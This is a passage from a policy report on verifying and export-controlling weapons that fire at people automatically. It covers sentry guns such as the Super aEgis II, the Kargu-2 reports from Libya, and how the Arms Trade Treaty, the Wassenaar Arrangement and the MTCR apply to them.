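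People may reveal problems that equipment inspections would miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews, partly because they can check whether loosely defined promises are being kept. A soldier could report that a commander expected operators to approve every alert, even if the gun's hardware and records were in order.

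| Method | What it could prove | Who would find out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement records | Somebody ordered a particular shot | A treaty organisation | Months to about a year later |
| Tamper-resistant chips | The gun's computer is running software that requires approval | Other governments | Possibly before any shot |
| Software register | The gun is running the version that lawyers reviewed | Mainly the defence ministry | Before each use |
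| Public demonstration | Engineers have removed the automatic mode | Invited observers | That day, with no guarantee about the next |
| Whistleblowers | Soldiers used a forbidden mode or approved everything | Inspectors, courts or the press | Unpredictably, perhaps years later |

### Can inspectors check a gun without learning its secrets?

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme protects secrets better than inspecting source code would, because the army keeps its videos to itself unless somebody questions a shot. They argue that a hacker who stole the treaty organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That seems too optimistic, because the stored times would still show when and how often an army's guns had fired.

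The delay also protects a drone unit better than a border post, because a sentry gun stays in place and its year-old video may still reveal the camera's blind spots. The army couldn't blur the landscape, since the blurred video would no longer match the hash. It could hash the picture of the target and the view of the operator separately, then hand over only what the inspectors needed.

The Ottawa Convention offers a workable compromise between inspection and secrecy. Its parties can vote by majority to send up to nine experts to a country suspected of a breach, with at least 72 hours' notice. The host may protect sensitive equipment and information, but must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Under a similar rule for sentry guns, the host might cover a gun's camera but let the experts test whether the gun could fire without its arming switch.

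Some governments will probably remain unconvinced. An American commission on AI called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it wanted research into ways of verifying it. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used such objections as a pretext for rejecting agreements they disliked.

### What a rule can do without inspectors

Countries regularly respect some weapons bans that have no way to check compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays can't detect. But armies may have found those weapons easy to give up. Letting weapons fire automatically could be much more useful to them in some battles, and Gubrud and Altmann accept that an army might secretly prepare to do it.

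The temptation should be weaker at a border, where operators usually have time to approve each shot. A ban would also affect how companies design and sell guns. DoDAAM and IAI advertised automatic weapons, but a company in a country that had banned automatic fire at people could hardly advertise that mode. It would also be difficult to hide a large development programme from every engineer, test crew and foreign intelligence service.

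A ban would change military training and make prosecution easier. Instructors could teach operators to refuse an order to switch on automatic fire. If national law made using the mode a crime, a prosecutor would only have to prove that an officer had knowingly switched it on, not that the officer had meant to kill a civilian. Engagement records would help prove this in a national court, even if no foreign inspector saw them. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for weapons' effects to be "traceable", but the experts' final text left that out.

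A ban without inspections probably wouldn't stop an army from keeping automatic software in reserve for a war. It could still protect a farmer beside the fence on an ordinary night, when the army has little to gain from the software and its officers would risk prosecution for using it.

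## Export controls on automated weapons

A government doesn't need a new treaty to stop its companies from exporting guns that fire at people automatically, because arms exports generally need a licence, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions. But whether a weapon needs a licence depends mostly on its gun, range or sensors, and rarely on whether a person or the weapon itself chooses the targets.

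### How a licence works

*Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that any export control system needs a list of controlled items, a way of controlling their export and a way of enforcing the rules. The maker of a sentry gun first checks each part of the sale against its country's list and applies for a licence. Officials then assess the risk by asking who the buyer is, how it has behaved and what it could do with the gun. The buyer signs an end-user undertaking, a promise about where the gun will go and what it will be used for, which usually bans passing it on without permission. After delivery, the exporting government may check that the buyer has kept this promise.

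Many governments do little to check on weapons after shipment. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), an EU official recommended post-shipment visits at a March 2026 meeting on the Arms Trade Treaty, while Chile's checks of this kind were limited. Such visits are mainly meant to confirm that the buyer still has the weapon, which an inspector can do by counting guns on towers without learning anything about their firing modes.

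### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms and light weapons. It had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026).

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty prohibits a party from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or violate another agreement it has joined. It also prohibits transfers that the party knows would supply weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, including attacks on civilians. The CCW experts removed their clause on transfers in September 2026. If a later treaty restored it, Article 6 would also prohibit countries that belonged to both treaties from authorising transfers that violated the clause.

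If Article 6 doesn't prohibit the sale, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and whether they would contribute to or undermine peace and security. The exporter must consider ways to reduce the risk and must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" remains. EU countries have to refuse at a "clear risk", which sounds like a lower threshold for refusal. Suppose officials expect a gun to protect an air base but see a clear danger that it will shoot farmers. The EU test points to a refusal, but a government applying only the treaty could argue that the benefit to security outweighs the danger.

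The treaty doesn't mention autonomy, which matters only in this assessment. Officials could reasonably conclude that a gun that can't tell a farmer from a soldier is more dangerous in automatic mode, and that locking the mode would reduce the risk.

The treaty has two gaps in its coverage of sentry guns. It covers a 12.7 mm machine gun as a light weapon, but a maker can sell the turret separately and let the buyer fit a gun it already owns. The treaty covers parts only if their form "provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon, and governments could disagree about whether a turret without a gun meets that condition. The treaty also doesn't mention software. If a company sent an update that enabled automatic fire two years after delivery, the treaty would not clearly require anyone to assess it.

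The parties' August 2026 conference asked a working group to continue discussing the treaty's scope. Control Arms, a coalition of campaigners, has warned that more discussion without a decision on next steps could leave the work without direction. At the March meeting some delegations raised artificial intelligence, but others thought ordinary small arms deserved more attention, which is understandable given how many people those weapons kill.

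### The Wassenaar lists and the missile regime

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. Nearly every part of a Super aEgis II falls under its *Munitions List* (2022). Entry ML1 covers machine guns up to 12.7 mm, and ML5 covers weapon control and target-tracking equipment. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that ML21 covers software "specially designed or modified" for a listed weapon, and ML22 covers the technical information needed to develop, produce or use it. The dual-use list covers some thermal cameras and drones sold for civilian purposes.

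A gun needs an export licence whether or not it has an automatic mode, so the licensing official may never ask about the mode. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), by an independent panel of scientists, found that export control regimes define weapons by characteristics such as weight, speed, range and payload, and that none addressed software as something that makes a weapon autonomous. The panel acknowledged that functions are hard to define and verify, because new software can change what a weapon does without changing anything a customs officer could measure.

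*Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) proposed using the Wassenaar Arrangement to control autonomous weapons, mainly to keep them away from armed groups and terrorists. That would now be difficult, because changes to its control lists need consensus and Russia is a member. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto blocked several additions, and by 2025 a growing number of countries and the EU had put the proposed items on their own lists instead. They could do the same with systems that fire at people automatically.

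The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members and covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers those that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members start from the presumption that they will refuse to export them. Members have more discretion over a second category, which includes missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but carry less than 500 kg.

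Harpy can fly more than 480 km, but SIPRI puts the payload of even the larger loitering weapons at 32 kg or less, so Harpy belongs in the second category. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with a range of only a few kilometres and falls below both thresholds. The regime therefore places tighter restrictions on a large drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight than on a small one that finds its own targets. One entry mentions autonomous flight, for drones that can spray chemicals, but it covers steering and not the choice of target.

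Even the range and payload thresholds have become less of an obstacle. In September 2025 the United States said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft, instead of treating them as missiles.

### National rules

Governments grant licences under their own laws, and the main exporters belong to different regimes.

| Exporter | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement | MTCR |
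|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Party | Member | Member |
| Israel | Signed, not a party | Not a member, but uses its lists | Not a member, but says it follows the guidelines |
| Türkiye | Signed, not a party | Member | Member |
| China | Party | Not a member | Not a member |
| United States | Signed, but has said it will not join | Member | Member |

South Korea's Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys the country's weapons, also licenses their export. Israel's defence ministry licenses marketing as well as export, so it could object to an automatic mode before a company offers it to buyers. Türkiye's defence ministry issues export licences, and the state also owns STM, which makes the Kargu-2, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). This ownership gives the government less reason to refuse a sale, because it profits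 from it. China controls drone exports according to features such as endurance and sensors. Since September 2024 it has also banned exports of otherwise uncontrolled civilian drones if the exporter knows that the buyer wants them for military purposes.

None of these four countries appears to treat automatic target selection as a reason for control in itself. The United States comes closest, with a munitions list entry for flight control systems that let drones swarm, including armed drones that coordinate their targeting. A single gun that fires by itself doesn't fit that entry, though it would need a licence as a weapon.

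American rules also restrict who can buy. Under the arms sales manual of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), foreign customers must generally belong to forces under their country's defence ministry, and other sales need special approval. Border guards under an interior ministry could therefore need that approval. Large sales normally go to Congress for review, but the secretary of state can waive this in an emergency. Army Recognition's *U.S. approves $2.1B FS-LIDS counter-drone system sale to UAE* reports one such waiver, from March 2026. The threat from drones may well have justified it, but the secretary could use the same power to let the sale of a more dangerous weapon skip congressional review.

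### A Super aEgis II sale to a Gulf state

The licence terms for the Super aEgis II guns in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates don't appear to be public. The BBC described the gun's use in the Gulf in 2015, and South Korea ratified the Arms Trade Treaty in 2016, so the first sales may have happened before South Korea had any duties under the treaty.

Suppose a Gulf state orders 20 guns and promises to require operator approval. The UAE has signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, and Qatar attended the 2026 conference as an observer, but this makes little difference because Articles 6 and 7 bind the exporter. Korean officials would ask where the guns were going, since a gun at a fenced desert air base poses much less risk to civilians than one on a land border that migrants cross. The buyer would then sign an undertaking that named the bases and forbade transfers to anyone else. The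 undertaking should also forbid mounting the turrets on vehicles, because SIPRI reports that DoDAAM sells a version called the Athena on an uncrewed ground vehicle.

DoDAAM would deliver the guns in the mode that requires a password and a manual command. If the licence required only that, the buyer could change the mode after delivery. iPRAW distinguishes "control by design" from "control in use", and points out that nobody can guarantee at the point of sale how much control people will exercise when they use the weapon. A licence can secure control by design, but the exporter depends on the buyer's promise for control in use.

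### What a licence could demand

| Condition | What it would require | How a buyer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked firing mode | A physical arming switch that resets after each engagement | Rewire the gun |
| No remote change | Software that nobody can alter over a network, and that accepts only updates signed by the maker | Replace the computer |
| Shutdown on lost contact | A gun that cannot fire when its link to the operator fails | Bypass the link check |
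| Logs | A tamper-evident record of every shot and change of mode | Disconnect the recorder and blame a fault |
| Inspection | Visits by the exporting government, some of them unannounced | Refuse entry once all the guns have arrived |

Makers already know how to build some of these features. SIPRI reports that Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at vehicles, appears to shut itself off if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with its operator. The American patent for a separate arming circuit describes one way to meet the first condition.

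Inspections alone work poorly if automatic fire is only a setting. If a base used it on 10 nights a year, one surprise visit on a random night would have a 2.7% chance of catching it, and four such visits would have about a 10% chance. An intact log would show all 10 nights at the next visit.

The ban on remote changes makes it harder for the maker to fix faults. The licence could require a DoDAAM technician to install each update in person and check the arming circuit at the same time. This would be slower, but it would let the exporter inspect the guns regularly.

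Buyers will resist anything that resembles a hidden off switch, since it would let a foreign government disarm their base in a crisis. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 bars the Pentagon's own AI suppliers from having such powers, and an Emirati general might reasonably want the same protection. A physical arming switch is easier to accept because it leaves the gun entirely under the buyer's control. It only requires that the buyer's operators, rather than the software, decide when to fire.

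### If the buyer alters the software

Suppose that in the third year, when 12 of the 20 guns have arrived, the buyer hires a contractor to enable automatic fire. This breaks the undertaking, but South Korea can't enforce its law on a Gulf air base or take the guns back. It can demand an explanation, suspend the licence for the other eight guns, stop supplying parts and refuse future sales.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) adds little once an export licence has been granted. Under Article 7(7), an exporter that later learns relevant new information is only "encouraged" to reassess the licence. Control Arms argued at the March 2026 meeting that governments should not treat reassessment as optional, but no delegation responded, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation.

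Maintenance probably gives the exporter more leverage than the undertaking does. Sengupta reports that the Bullfrog contract Allen Control Systems announced with South Korea and the UAE includes operator training, technical assistance and maintenance. A buyer that broke its promises could lose all three. Israel once used this kind of leverage under American pressure. China had bought Harpy drones in the 1990s and sent some of the equipment back to Israel in 2004 for work that Washington feared was an upgrade. Israel reportedly returned the equipment without upgrading it.

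If the buyer instead asks DoDAAM to make the change, which StrategyPage says the company will do for most of the safety features, Korean law requires licences for both the new software and the engineers' help. Supplying either without a licence would be an offence. A government can therefore block the easiest route to automatic fire by adding one condition to the maker's licence. It still has to detect violations, and SIPRI notes that authorities can't easily see software crossing a border. They may need digital forensics to prove that a company sent it.

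### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon attacking people comes from Libya, a country under an arms embargo. In 2020 forces loyal to its UN-recognised government drove those of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote in March 2021 that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator (reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

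That wording leaves several things unproved. The first sentence lists different types of drone, joined by "or", without identifying which hit which target. The second describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but doesn't establish that the link was off during any particular attack. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, according to material in the ICRC casebook. The Panel reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces under attack from drones of both kinds, but did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the experts implied there had been such deaths, while Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) describes only a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM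 denied the drone could strike autonomously.

These accounts don't trace how the drones reached Libya either. The most likely supplier is Türkiye, which was giving the Tripoli government military support and owned the manufacturer. A UN embargo had been in force since 2011 and covered rifles as well as autonomous drones. A special rule on autonomy would therefore have changed nothing, because whichever government supplied the drones was already ignoring a much broader ban. Even a party to the Arms Trade Treaty might have avoided its licensing rules by sending its own troops with the drones, because the treaty exempts weapons that a state moves for its own use and continues to own.

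SIPRI found clear evidence that weapons were still reaching embargoed destinations in Libya in 2025. Export controls can stop a company from selling weapons against its government's wishes, but they are much less effective when the government wants the weapons delivered.

### How much can export controls achieve?

A buyer who can't get an automated gun may be able to make one. StrategyPage reported in 2020 that Kongsberg alone had delivered more than 20,000 remote-controlled gun mounts. These already aim and fire electronically, so a skilled team could automate them by adding a computer and recognition software. Export controls generally exempt software in the public domain, and iPRAW notes that developers of open-source software want it to spread. SIPRI thinks officials have a better chance of controlling training data and finished models, because arms makers often collect and label their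 own images, which makes the military purpose easier to show. But a general model that recognises people can be used in cars as well as guns.

Ordinary hardware is also hard to control. The Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike carried Nvidia computers, despite years of Western restrictions on exports to Russia. Some suppliers are outside the control regimes, and GCSP (2020), a Geneva security policy centre, called limited membership the main weakness of the Arms Trade Treaty, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime. A country also needs no export licence to put its own guns on its own border.

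These problems are much worse for small drones than for sentry guns. Dozens of companies can assemble a drone from commercial parts, but in 2017 SIPRI found only two countries that produced and sold sentry guns for use against people. If those two, South Korea and Israel, had both refused to license automatic fire, buyers would have had no ready-made alternative. The market has grown since, and the United States would now have to join them because of the Bullfrog. The three governments could still refuse licences under their existing laws, without Russia's consent. A determined buyer could convert a remote-controlled gun, but it would have to test the software itself and do without the maker's support.

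iPRAW concluded that export controls can complement rules on the use of autonomous weapons but not replace them. Officials who have to judge whether a sale is too risky need some standard of adequate human control, and SIPRI says that governments still have no clear norms that translate into licensing rules. It suggests that they state which military uses of AI deserve strict control, such as building it into fully autonomous weapons.

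South Korea could begin with a narrower policy and refuse to license any gun that can fire at people without an operator's approval. Some buyers might object because they want automatic fire available in case of a mass attack. But DoDAAM has said that all its customers require operator approval. If that is still true, the policy would only remove a mode that none of them uses.
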